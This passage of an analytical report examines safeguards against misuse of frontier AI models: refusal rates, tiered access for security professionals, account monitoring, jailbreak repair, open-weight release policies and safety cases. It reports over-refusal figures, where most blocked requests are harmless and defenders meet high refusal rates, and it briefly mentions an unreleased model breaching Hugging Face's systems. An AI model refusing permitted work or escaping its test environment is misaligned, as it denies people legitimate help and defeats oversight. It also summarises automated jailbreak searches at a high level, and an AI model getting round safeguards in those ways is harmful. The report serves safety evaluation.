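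By this measure, Astra still answered about one in six of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. That is much worse than the 97–98% in OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, even though SecureBio had the extra safeguards switched on. However, OpenAI scored its model against its own policy, whereas SecureBio decided for itself which requests deserved a refusal and may have drawn the line more strictly. Some of the answers may also have been of little use, since SecureBio had noted when it assessed Sol that the answers that got through varied in how risky they were. The same system could meet or fail a commitment to "refuse 95% of dangerous requests" depending on whose list of requests the tester uses, so the commitment should specify that list.

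A 4.7% rate of wrongful refusals is a bigger problem than it sounds, because harmless requests are so much more common than dangerous ones. Suppose one biology request in 1,000 is dangerous and the system performs as it did in the SecureBio test. Out of 100,000 requests, it would block 83 dangerous ones and about 4,700 harmless ones, so roughly 98% of blocked requests would be harmless. Everyday questions are probably easier to judge than those in the test, which would improve the ratio, but most blocked requests would still be harmless.

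Tests with fixed questions cannot show what a skilled attacker would find, so OpenAI also had four private companies search for jailbreaks. Unlike ordinary users, the companies could see which stage of the system had blocked each attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. For cyberattacks, severity depends on how much forbidden help the jailbreak unlocks and how capable the model remains while jailbroken. OpenAI does not report how many hours this work took, so readers cannot use it to estimate how long an attacker would need.

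OpenAI's own automated search did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of security flaws, and the company then introduced fixes. One measured part of this search took the equivalent of an estimated 200,000 hours, or almost 23 years, on a single Nvidia A100 chip. The automated attackers had access to the model's reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies, which made their task easier than an outsider's. But the result suggests that the outside testers' lack of findings reflected the limits of their search at least as much as the strength of the system.

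### Different access for different users

A security team may need to write an exploit to find out whether a flaw in its software is serious, and a criminal would ask for the same program. No classifier can distinguish the two requests from their text alone. If the model's developer blocks both, it hinders the people who fix software. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many of them were running into high refusal rates across the leading models.

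OpenAI sets different limits depending on who the user is. Its Daybreak programme has two tiers for approved security professionals, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue gives them the general models with looser classifiers, but the models still decline some requests because their refusal training stays in place. Daybreak Red gives access to separate models that OpenAI has trained to be better at security work and to refuse less of it.

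The effect is large. OpenAI measured how often its general models completed two kinds of task with standard access and with Daybreak Blue.

| Task | Sol, standard | Sol, Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Blue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Playing the attacker in an authorised exercise | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Astra is far more capable than Sol, but it did slightly less of this work for an ordinary customer. How much of the work a model did depended almost entirely on the customer's account.

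Daybreak Blue makes little difference to the most sensitive requests, such as building a chain of exploits or getting round a login system. OpenAI reported that Sol completed 1.5% of these with standard access and 2.0% with Blue, while Astra completed 3.5% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol available only through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. Loosening the classifiers for Blue users barely changed the result, so the model's own training was blocking these requests.

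On 5 November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which it also rates "Critical", to selected Red customers. The news service CNA reported that all approved Red customers would get it over the following weeks. OpenAI says the model outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks, even when Astra does not refuse, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* lists correspondingly stricter conditions, including continuous monitoring, special oversight of work on critical infrastructure, and a rule that customers can use high-risk tools only from network addresses approved in advance.

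| | Astra, standard | Astra, Daybreak Blue | GPT-6 Cyber, Daybreak Red |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can use it | General customers | Approved defenders | Selected Red customers at first |
| Exploits and simulated attacks | Rarely completes them | Usually completes them | Built for this work |
| Main restriction | Refusals and classifiers | The model's own refusals, monitoring | Vetting, approved addresses, monitoring |

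Keeping such a model from defenders would also have a downside, because attackers could find flaws that defenders had missed without it. OpenAI told CNA that its researchers had used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, classed as high severity.

Vetting establishes who customers are and what they say they will do. OpenAI verifies identities and requires legal declarations, and since September it has made individual Daybreak users log in with hardware security keys. These measures don't reveal what an approved person intends, and they do little to stop an intruder who takes over a computer on which an approved user is already logged in. OpenAI lists compromised trusted accounts as a threat. The alleged use of Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's credentials would be a similar failure.

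Some defenders think the limits are still too tight. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that security researchers feel Daybreak Blue leaves them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. This objection is strong if those models are nearly as capable as Astra, because the restrictions then mostly inconvenience honest people. It is weaker if Astra is much more capable, since the restrictions would deny attackers something they could not get elsewhere. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concedes part of the point by saying that it expected its safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends.

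A commitment to "restricted access" is vague, because the phrase can describe access for ten people or ten thousand. OpenAI says that thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak, and it is widening access to GPT-6 Cyber within weeks of release. That may be reasonable, but a promise of vetted access is worth much more if it states a maximum number of users, or at least commits the developer to publishing the number and testing again before it admits a much larger group.

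### Watching accounts

The safeguards described so far mostly apply to one conversation at a time. Account monitoring checks for patterns over days or weeks, such as a user repeatedly returning to the same forbidden subject from different angles.

Monitoring exchanges and closing accounts matters most where a harmful project needs many answers. OpenAI says it is less concerned about the model giving a single harmful biology answer, because it assumes that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help with problems in the laboratory. Monitoring that misses most exchanges can still be quite strong against a long project. Suppose a novice needs 40 dangerous answers, and each exchange has a 10% chance of being caught and the account closed. The novice then has only about a 1.5% chance of collecting all 40 answers from one account.

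A novice can weaken this safeguard by spreading the 40 questions over 40 accounts. By the same arithmetic, the developer then closes about four accounts and the novice still gets some 36 answers. To prevent this, the developer has to recognise that one person is behind all the accounts. OpenAI also acknowledges that a user can assemble a harmful plan across different sessions, accounts and products, from steps that are each permissible.

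When an account crosses a risk threshold, OpenAI can examine it more closely, in some cases with human reviewers. It can then add monitoring, block more subjects, invite the user to apply for vetted access, or suspend or ban the account. It has also trained Astra to apply a stricter policy when instructed, so that for higher-risk accounts it refuses most cyber requests that could serve either attack or defence. The steps short of a ban are useful because the evidence against an account is often ambiguous, and a ban would be harsh for a user whose question was misunderstood.

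Restricting individual users is harder when a business builds its own product on the model, because thousands of people may reach the model through one account. OpenAI lets these businesses attach an identifier to each end user's requests, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off everyone else. But the identifier is optional, and OpenAI depends on the business to assign it honestly. All monitoring also requires the developer to examine what its customers write, which some customers will accept less readily than others.

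### Repairing the system after a jailbreak

When a tester or user reports a jailbreak, the developer reproduces it, identifies which safeguards it got past, and blocks it. Updating a classifier is usually the quickest fix, because retraining the main model takes longer and can change its behaviour elsewhere. OpenAI has a team responding to jailbreaks around the clock and is working with other companies on a common scale for rating their severity.

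A repair can easily be so narrow that it blocks only the reported wording, and a small change may then bring the jailbreak back. A later model may also reopen a gap that an earlier one had closed. OpenAI therefore tests each new model against old jailbreaks and systematic variations on them. None of the previously reported cyber jailbreaks or their variations led Astra to produce a successful exploit on the company's benchmark. A repair that is too broad also blocks harmless requests, so each round of repairs can add to the wrongful refusals.

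How quickly a developer discovers a jailbreak usually matters more than how quickly it repairs it, though these policies give much attention to repair speed. Suppose a jailbreak circulates privately for 30 days before the developer hears of it, and the repair then takes three days. Cutting the repair to one day reduces total exposure from 33 days to 31, or by about 6%. Finding the jailbreak in half the time reduces it to 18 days, or by about 45%. Developers therefore have reason to run bug bounties, and to commit to a certain amount of continuous searching as well as a time limit for repairs. Even with faster discovery, a developer cannot take back the answers people received before the repair.

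### Whether the layers fail together

Developers often defend imperfect safeguards by pointing out that an attacker has to get past all of them. How much protection this gives depends on whether the safeguards fail on the same attempts.

The published scores for each layer of safeguards don't determine how much misuse gets through the whole system, because the layers may miss the same attempts. Suppose people make 1,000 attempts to misuse a model. Its refusal training alone would miss 20% of them, and its classifier alone would miss 5%. If the misses are independent, the classifier misses 5% of the 200 attempts that get past the refusal training, so ten succeed (1% of the total). But if the 50 attempts that the classifier misses are all among those 200, then 50 succeed (5%), and the refusal training stops nothing that the classifier would have missed.

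Misuse attempts that are hard for one layer of safeguards to catch are often hard for another. A request in an obscure language, or one that hides its subject well, may get past both. The layers may also have learned from the same examples, or from a written policy that omits some danger. OpenAI trains its model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards". This should help with difficult requests and shared examples, but it helps less with omissions in the policy if both layers enforce the same one.

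An intelligent attacker makes matters worse, because the 1,000 attempts are not a random sample. Once somebody finds and shares a method that beats both layers, most of the next 1,000 attempts might succeed, so an average over past attacks does little to predict how many will. Account monitoring probably fails more independently than the other layers, because it relies on a person's behaviour over time rather than the wording of a single message.

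A developer can measure the overlap by collecting the attempts that got past the refusal training, 200 in this example, and counting how many the classifier stops. If it stops 190, the misses are independent, and if it stops 150, they coincide completely. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing safeguards both individually and in combination, partly because components that work well alone can have weaknesses together. A commitment should therefore set its standard for the whole system. A company that reports only the separate scores and multiplies them is assuming that the misses are independent, the more favourable of the two cases, when it could have tested this.

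### When the developer publishes the weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses the same safeguards that it would lose to a thief.

| Safeguard | What remains once anyone can download the model |
| --- | --- |
| Filtered training data | The gap in knowledge, until someone trains the model on the missing material or supplies it in a request |
| Refusal training | The refusals, until someone trains them away |
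| Classifiers | Nothing, unless the new user chooses to install some |
| Vetted access and account monitoring | Nothing |
| Repair | A better version for those who want it, while old copies stay as they are |

In December 2025 Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* said that safeguards on open-weight models were trivial to remove and that preventing their misuse was more or less impossible with the techniques then available. It gave the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model that people discovered after its release could produce sexual images of children. The model's distributors eventually withdrew it, but copies still circulate.

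Filtered data and other limits on capability matter more for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because an attacker has to get the missing knowledge elsewhere. This is much harder for a novice, who may not know what is missing, than for an expert. Some Chinese developers, including Alibaba and Tencent, have released advanced models with reduced offensive cyber abilities, according to Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026), a Bulgarian news report.

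The other option is to withhold the weights. DeepSeek, best known for its open-weight models, had given no sign of considering this. The Russian newspaper AiF's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?* (2026) notes that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in July 2026 that openness was an unshakeable principle, even for the most powerful models. But on 3 December the company published its *DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary*, which for the first time sets conditions under which it would withhold weights.

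The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over AI. DeepSeek assigns a model one of three levels in each area, so a model with mediocre general scores can still reach the top level in one of them. The conditions below come from a summary in *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*, a report by the Chinese technology site ITHome. A "red line" is a level of risk the company regards as unacceptable.

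| Level | The model's ability | Condition for publishing the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | DeepSeek may publish |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the world's best | Red-line analysis, strict mitigations, explicit approval and a test without safeguards; DeepSeek also considers releasing in stages |
| L3 | Equal to or above the world's best | No publication unless DeepSeek can show, and record internally, a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the red line |

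If an L3 model does not meet the condition, DeepSeek can delay it, publish a different model instead or limit some of its abilities, Inc. Russia reports. The Vietnamese agency Bnews reports in *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI* that the company has also set up an ethics committee of at least seven people, possibly including outsiders, to oversee the policy. DeepSeek has not announced that it will withhold any particular model.

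Two features of DeepSeek's policy address the loss of safeguards well. The company decides separately whether to offer a model through its own service and whether to publish the weights, so approving one does not approve the other. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains that it also plans to test models intended for download without the protections of its online service. That is the right starting point, though a full test would also include training the model to stop refusing.

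The levels are a weaker part of the design because they compare a model with its rivals rather than with a fixed degree of danger. This is sensible in one respect, since someone who can already download a stronger model gains little from a weaker one. But it also means that the least cautious developer in effect sets the standard for DeepSeek too. Suppose DeepSeek builds a model that equals the world's best at planning cyberattacks, and withholds it as L3. Two years later the best models have improved, and the same model would be L2. If a competitor then publishes the weights of a stronger model, DeepSeek's model becomes L1 and DeepSeek may publish it, even though it is no safer than when it was withheld.

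At L3 the commitment sets a firm consequence but leaves the standard open. According to Actualno, DeepSeek says its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and on an international discussion that is still taking shape. The required record of the safety margin is internal, so outsiders who saw that the company had published an L3 model could not use the record to check what had counted as a margin or whether it was sufficient. Publishing the test results would help, though this is uncommon. The research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by Actualno, found published safety results for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies.

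Releasing an L2 model in stages also works only if the developer can reverse the early stages. Meta could not reverse its limited release of LLaMA. A developer that wants to learn from a limited release should start with its own online service, where it can still change the safeguards or withdraw the model, and release the weights last.

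## How to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable

DeepSeek requires a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and a red line before it publishes its strongest models. Every developer of a dangerous model has to make a similar judgement. Its tests provide refusal rates, hours of failed attacks and the number of days its staff took to notice a simulated intruder, but none of these is a measure of risk. The developer has to use them to estimate how likely a disaster is, then decide whether that likelihood is low enough.

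Safety engineers usually describe a risk by how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. They distinguish inherent risk, which exists before any safeguards, from residual risk, which remains after safeguards are applied. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts this approach with that of frontier AI developers, who mostly use capability thresholds as a proxy for risk, although these thresholds only show when safeguards are required.

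### From test results to a decision

A developer can get from its tests to a decision in six steps:

1. State the harm, for example an attack by a novice that kills more than 1,000 people, and the period the estimate covers.
2. Estimate the risk if the model answered everyone and had no safeguards.
3. Estimate how much of that risk the safeguards remove, including the chance that one of them fails completely.
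4. State how uncertain these estimates are.
5. Compare the result with a limit written down beforehand.
6. Name the person or body that accepts the remaining risk.

Suppose a developer puts the risk without safeguards at 1% a year. Its behavioural safeguards remove 95% of that, which leaves 0.05%. But there is also a 10% chance that someone steals the weights during the year, and a stolen copy restores the full 1%, because the thief can run it without the filters. If the theft happens on the first day of the year, the total is:

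0.9 × 0.05% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.145%

The developer could then spend its budget on better filters or on better security.

| | Risk removed by behavioural safeguards | Chance of theft | Risk if no theft, weighted | Risk after theft, weighted | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 95% | 10% | 0.045% | 0.1% | 0.145% |
| Better filters | 99% | 10% | 0.009% | 0.1% | 0.109% |
| Better security | 95% | 1% | 0.0495% | 0.01% | about 0.06% |

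The better filters let through a fifth as much risk as before, but the total risk falls by only a quarter. Better security cuts the total by almost 60%. With these numbers, even perfect filters could not bring it below 0.1%.

Now suppose the developer publishes the 1%, the 95% and a limit of 0.1%, and announces that it has met the limit, but keeps its theft estimate secret. A reader can work out only that the total is between 0.05%, if theft is impossible, and 1%, if it is certain. The announcement is true only if the chance of theft is below about 5.3%, and the reader can't check that, however good the published evidence on the filters is.

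A company has some reason not to publish an exact estimate of how easily someone could steal its model weights, but it could publish an upper bound. With a bound such as "below 5%", the reader could complete the calculation, and a thief would learn very little. The reader would still have to decide whether to believe the figure, but could at least see that the conclusion depended on it.

Anthropic made a judgement of this kind, without publishing a number, when it excluded more insiders from its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025. It reasoned that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to give large numbers of people an unguarded model. It also thought that few employees could steal the weights, so they did not significantly affect the level of risk, according to the change log in its current policy. This may be right, but showing that theft is less likely than a jailbreak is not enough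 to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. In the example above, theft is much less likely than not and still causes more than two-thirds of the remaining risk.

The risk from theft also grows with time, because nobody can recall a stolen copy. If the chance of theft stays at 10% a year, there is a 41% chance that someone has stolen the weights by the end of the fifth year. The risk in that year is then about 0.44%, three times the first year's figure. (This overstates the problem if anyone can legally download an equally capable model by then.) A developer that reports only the first year's risk leaves out most of the harm a theft could do.

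The fourth step, stating the uncertainty, tends to produce an uncomfortably wide range. Suppose the developer's experts can only agree that the risk without safeguards is between 0.3% and 3%, that the safeguards remove between 80% and 99% of it, and that the chance of theft is between 2% and 30%. The total could then be anywhere from about 0.009% to 1.3%. It would reach either extreme only if all three estimates were wrong in the same direction, but a developer that reports only 0.145% is still hiding most of what it knows about the uncertainty.

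### What failed attacks can establish

A successful attack proves that the safeguards have a flaw, but a failed attack proves much less. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that tests of dangerous abilities establish only lower bounds on what a model can do, because a model that fails a task might succeed with better prompting.

If every test attack fails, the number of attempts gives an upper bound on the attack success rate. As mentioned earlier, 300 independent failures put the rate below about 1%. This bound holds with 95% confidence because attacks with a 1% chance of success would fail 300 times in a row only about 5% of the time (0.99^300). As a rule of thumb, the upper bound is three divided by the number of attempts, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts with no successes. A single success in 300 attempts raises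 the bound to about 1.6%.

The bound assumes that the attempts are independent. If ten testers each try 30 variations on one idea, and the variations tend to fail together, the 300 attempts may provide little more evidence than ten independent ones, and ten failures give an upper bound of 26%. The bound also applies only to attacks like those tested, so 300 failures with existing kinds of jailbreak are no evidence about a new kind.

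An attacker who can try repeatedly may succeed even if each attempt is unlikely to work. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that attackers given ten tries succeeded about half the time at prompt injection, which means giving a model inputs designed to get round its safeguards. If the tries were independent, each would need only about a 7% chance of success for this to happen. The figures come from developers' tests of models released between April 2024 and July 2025. The success rate had been falling, so it may be lower for newer systems.

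The "95%" in the worked example is the share of disasters that the safeguards prevent, which is different from a refusal rate. A filter that stops 99% of attempts might prevent very few disasters if one dangerous answer is enough and the attacker can try hundreds of times, but nearly all of them if the attacker needs 40 answers and loses the account after the third failed attempt. To convert a refusal rate into a share of disasters prevented, the developer has to make an argument about what attackers need and how long they will persist.

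### How a safety case orders the argument

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The writer breaks a broad claim into smaller ones until each is supported by evidence a reader can inspect, so a reader who rejects the conclusion can point to the claim that fails.

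Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote one for an invented developer. Its main claim is that an AI assistant does not raise the risk of large-scale harm above a threshold, T. In simplified form, three claims support it:

- The only way the assistant could raise the risk that far is by helping novices along one particular route to the harm.
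- While the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its own procedures, that help does not take the risk above T.
- The safeguards will stay in place.

The second claim takes the most work to support. The developer hires people to attack the safeguards and gives them a set of harmful requests that experts consider representative. It then measures how many hours each attacker needs to get useful answers, rather than the share of attempts the safeguards block. Attackers keep working even when their accounts would have been banned, but the developer adds the time a real user would need to get another account to their totals.

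Clymer and colleagues also set conditions for the attackers, who should be more skilled than the novices they stand in for, have at least the same resources, earn large sums when they succeed, and own no shares in the developer. The developer may not train its safeguards on their attacks, except through routine repairs it would make anyway.

The next step converts hours into risk with what they call an uplift model:

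risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of people who attempt the harm each year and *D* is the damage if one succeeds. The function *p(t)* gives the chance of success after working for time *t*, and *f(t)* describes how long these people are willing to work. Safeguards increase the time an attacker needs to reach a given chance of success, because the attacker must also find jailbreaks, but they don't change the chance of eventual success. The developer then subtracts the risk that would exist without its assistant.

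In a simplified example with invented numbers, ten people a year start a project, and 5% of those who finish succeed. With an unguarded assistant, the project takes eight weeks, and 30% of them would persist that long. Safeguards add 12 weeks, and only 3% would persist for all 20 weeks, so the expected number of successes falls from 0.15 to 0.015 a year. Without any assistant, the project takes 30 weeks, 1% would persist, and the expected number of successes is 0.005 a year. Compared with no assistant, the guarded assistant therefore adds 0.01 successes a year, or about one a century.

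Measuring time works with any safeguards, so a developer can replace a classifier with identity checks and run the same test again. But the risk estimate also depends on how long people intent on mass murder would keep trying, and nobody can survey them. If a developer assumes that 3% would persist for 20 weeks and the true figure is 6%, the added risk is two and a half times the estimate, and no test of the safeguards would reveal the mistake.

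Clymer and colleagues admit that theirs is a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and that some of its assumptions are false, though a developer can choose each one to err on the side of caution. They still think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none, but warn that a developer that is too cautious at every step will keep raising false alarms.

The developer in their example gives itself a month to fix a failing safeguard or restrict access. They checked whether a month was short enough by simulating the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With their example figures, the risk took three months to pass the threshold, because a novice's project takes months. A month would be far too long for a harm that someone could cause in a few days, and they leave that problem open.

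The example covers only safeguards on a developer's own service. It supports the third claim, that safeguards will stay in place, partly with the judgement that nobody outside the company seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove them. But stealing the weights would remove those safeguards. In the earlier calculation, a perfect safety case of this kind would justify the 0.05% but leave out the larger contribution from theft.

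### What the UK guidance asks for

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* also explicitly excludes theft. It recommends a five-step process for safeguards against misuse. First, the developer states what its safeguards must achieve, which attackers it has in mind and what it is assuming. Second, it lists its safeguards, sorted into those that stop the system giving dangerous help, those that keep attackers from accessing it, and those that keep the other two working over time. Third, it gathers evidence that the safeguards are good enough, and has third parties collect or assess some of it. Fourth, it plans regular reassessments. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards achieve what they must.

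The Institute advises developers to show this justification to relevant outsiders and to publish a version, redacted if necessary. The process is voluntary, and each developer writes its own requirement at the first step, so a company could set an easy target and meet it. But it would have to write the target down before gathering the evidence, which most frameworks don't require.

A shared pass mark for safeguards would need shared tests, which do not exist yet. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* states that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work, how they compare between models, or how much stronger they should become as models improve. It recommends common benchmarks and a separate judgement for each way of offering a model. Separate judgements would matter for a model such as GPT-6 Astra, where the customer's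 account determines which requests get through. GovAI also sketches "safeguard levels" for different kinds of attacker, which could grade protection against misuse roughly as RAND's scale grades protection against theft.

### Arguments written after the fact

A safety case can also become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a formality that merely approves a decision somebody has already made. Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety engineering and law, think that AI developers risk this because they typically write the case once the model is finished. The argument is then little more than that the company tested the system and found nothing wrong. Aircraft makers also test their engines, against bird strikes for instance, but their main argument is about the design choices they made from the start to prevent a crash.

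By the time a model is ready for release, its developer has spent a great deal of money on it and wants to conclude that the risk is acceptable. A developer that begins the safety case before training can still change the training data or decide to build something else. Feakins and colleagues also point out that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate fields, and that combining them has proved difficult in practice. That may help explain why the published example covers only the developer's own service. A developer that wants a figure for the total risk has to combine the two kinds of case.

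OpenAI has moved towards safety cases since July 2026, when one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that in September OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said the unexpected complexity of each new generation of models made it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. By 18 November it had introduced safety cases, a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another review before release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

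The breach illustrates why the argument needs a structure that reviewers can inspect. OpenAI concluded from the breach that it should not rely on isolated test environments alone to contain highly capable models. In a written safety case, "the test environment has no route to the internet" would be a separate claim, and a reviewer could have asked for the evidence.

Opinions may differ on how close developers had come to a complete argument before these changes. The forum post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* says that OpenAI, and especially Anthropic, had decent evidence that their biological safeguards were robust, but not a full safety case. Google DeepMind had published much less.

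### If nothing is fixed in advance

In the earlier example, the developer's remaining risk was 0.145%. The developer has promised to keep the risk "acceptable". Its staff had a limit of 0.1% in mind, but nobody wrote it down, and the release date is two weeks away. The table shows four ways the developer could get the model approved for release.

| What the developer changes | What it can then report |
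| --- | --- |
| It lowers its estimate of theft from 10% to 5% | A risk of just under 0.1% |
| It counts only attacks that kill more than 10,000 people, which excludes a third of the disasters | A risk of just under 0.1% |
| It subtracts the 0.1% risk that a rival's model already poses | An added risk of 0.045% |
| It decides that the model's benefits justify a limit of 0.2% | A risk within the limit |

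None of these changes makes anyone safer, yet the developer could defend every one of them. For example, the security team may really have overestimated the risk of theft. Outsiders cannot tell an honest correction from a convenient one, and people working to a deadline may not be able to either. A promise like this is very hard to break, because showing a breach would require knowing what result the developer would have accepted as a failure, and no such result exists.

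A developer can set three things in advance: its measures, the evidence it will gather, and the limit on remaining risk. If it sets only the measures, an auditor can confirm that they are in place but can't tell from that how much risk remains. If it sets only the evidence, it has to publish the results of a particular test but can call any result acceptable. If it sets only the limit, it can adjust its risk estimates until they fit, as in the first two rows of the table.

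A developer can safely leave its choice of measures open if it specifies both the evidence it will use and the limit it must meet, as in the rewritten version of Amazon's clause. For example, it might promise that skilled attackers, recruited and paid in a stated way, will need at least 12 weeks to get useful answers to a set of requests that experts have chosen. For theft of model weights, it could specify the attacker's starting position and the time allowed, as in the decoy test described earlier.

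This does not prove that 12 weeks is enough, and people will disagree about that for the same reasons they disagree about the uplift model. But they can argue about it before anyone knows the result, when the developer has less to gain from a particular answer.

### Four standards in use

OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but the company itself judges what is sufficient. Its *Preparedness Framework* promises to explain how the company will confirm this internally and show it externally. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which introduced this version, said the requirements behind "sufficiently minimize" were now stronger. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* approved of the general direction of the misuse safeguards but found it very unclear what level of assurance would be enough. OpenAI said in August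 2026 that it was rewriting the framework again, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

Anthropic sets a standard for the reasoning by asking for a "strong argument" that neither users nor thieves will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This standard is better than OpenAI's phrase because it covers theft and calls for an argument whose premises a reader can challenge. Anthropic also commits to analysing, in its Risk Reports, the absolute risk that remains from each threat after its safeguards.

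It is hard to decide what counts as strong. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and thinks third parties should ultimately judge whether such arguments are adequate. "Significantly more likely" is also open to interpretation. If the yearly risk rises from 0.1% to 0.12%, it has grown by a fifth but by only 0.02 percentage points, so readers could disagree about whether the increase is significant.

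A third approach judges a model by how much risk it adds to what already exists, which developers call marginal risk. DeepSeek's levels rest on the same idea, which is reasonable up to a point. Anthropic also relied on this idea when it dropped its promise to keep absolute risk acceptable. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the world could be less safe.

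But small increases in risk can add up. Suppose each of five successive models adds 0.05 percentage points to the yearly risk, compared with the best model available when it appears. Each passes a test that allows 0.05 points, but together they add 0.25. Developers also choose different baselines, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points out, so two of them can report the same marginal risk and mean different things. A baseline with a fixed date helps with both problems and makes the accumulated increase visible. OpenAI compares the biological help its models give with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons refers, as an example, to a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

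Anthropic puts some limits on its use of this argument. If it judges the absolute risk from the industry's models to be high, and goes ahead partly because rivals pose similar risks, it has to explain how its models and safeguards compare with theirs. If the comparison plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group may review the judgement and a board committee oversees it. At both companies, the people who accept the risk work for or govern the company that profits from it.

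Anthropic also commits to explaining whether a model's benefits justify its risks. Any sensible decision has to consider benefits, but this test sets no firm limit on risk, because the acceptable risk rises with the forecast benefit. If a disaster would kill 100,000 people, a yearly chance of 0.145% amounts to 145 expected deaths a year. A forecast that the model will save 150 lives a year through faster drug research would justify that risk, and a forecast of 1,500 would justify more than ten times as much. Such forecasts are easy to make and slow to disprove, and the people who would die in the disaster may not be the ones who get the drugs. Benefits are a better reason to accept a risk below a fixed limit than to exceed the limit.

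Of these four standards, comparison with a dated baseline is the easiest for an outsider to test, provided that the old tools are still available. An outsider can give one group of novices the tools available in 2021 and another group the new model with its safeguards on, then compare how well they do. This test would not cover theft of the model's weights, and it would measure how much the model helps novices rather than how much harm results. For the other three standards, an outsider can examine the company's reasoning but has nothing to measure it against.

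### Would a numerical limit be falsely precise?

Many developers would reply that nobody can estimate risk precisely enough to use a limit such as 0.1% a year. The range calculated earlier, from 0.009% to 1.3%, is good evidence for their view. A company could choose inputs that produce the result it wants, and the decimal places would make a guess look like a measurement. A limit also need not be numerical. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) defines risk thresholds by likelihood and severity but allows wording such as going ahead only if the risk is "deemed low", and it does not propose thresholds as the only test.

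Nuclear power is a useful comparison because its regulators have used numbers for decades to describe very rare events. For accidents at a site that would kill 100 or more people, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation has a basic target of no more than one in 100,000 years, and an ideal of one in ten million. Such accidents are too rare to measure directly, so engineers estimate their frequency from the known failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies. The target guides inspectors' judgement but does not replace it. An operator that meets it must still reduce the risk further where that is reasonably practicable, and the regulator, not the operator, decides whether the safety case is good enough.

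These risk estimates have sometimes been too low. American regulators have long used a benchmark of one severe core accident per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. By the end of 2011, after Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, five commercial reactors had melted down in roughly 14,500 reactor-years worldwide, or about one per 2,900 reactor-years. The comparison is rough, because most of those reactors had other designs and other regulators. Still, people could notice the gap only because somebody had written down a number. At Fukushima, engineers could also trace the failure to one flood, which disabled backup systems that were not supposed to fail together.

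AI developers lack the long record of component failures that makes the nuclear estimates possible. They also face opponents who, unlike a failing pump, can choose when to act, such as on a night when the backup generator is under repair. Nuclear regulators treat deliberate attacks differently from accidents for much the same reason. In the United States, they define an attacking force with certain numbers, skills and weapons, require power stations to be able to defeat it, and test the guards with mock attacks. They generally do not ask a station to show that sabotage will happen less than once in a given number of years.

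Nuclear practice therefore partly supports the developers' objection. For theft and misuse, it suggests using a defined attacker and a realistic trial instead of a yearly probability. RAND's security levels and the 12-week test are standards of this kind. But nuclear practice does not support leaving the standard open, since the operator knows before the mock attack what its guards have to withstand.

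Rough probabilities are still worth calculating because some conclusions hold even when the inputs are badly wrong. The 1% risk without safeguards is the most speculative number in the worked example, but the risk from the service and the risk from theft are both proportional to it. If the true figure were 0.1% or 5%, theft would still account for more than two-thirds of the remaining risk, and the developer should still improve its security before its filters.

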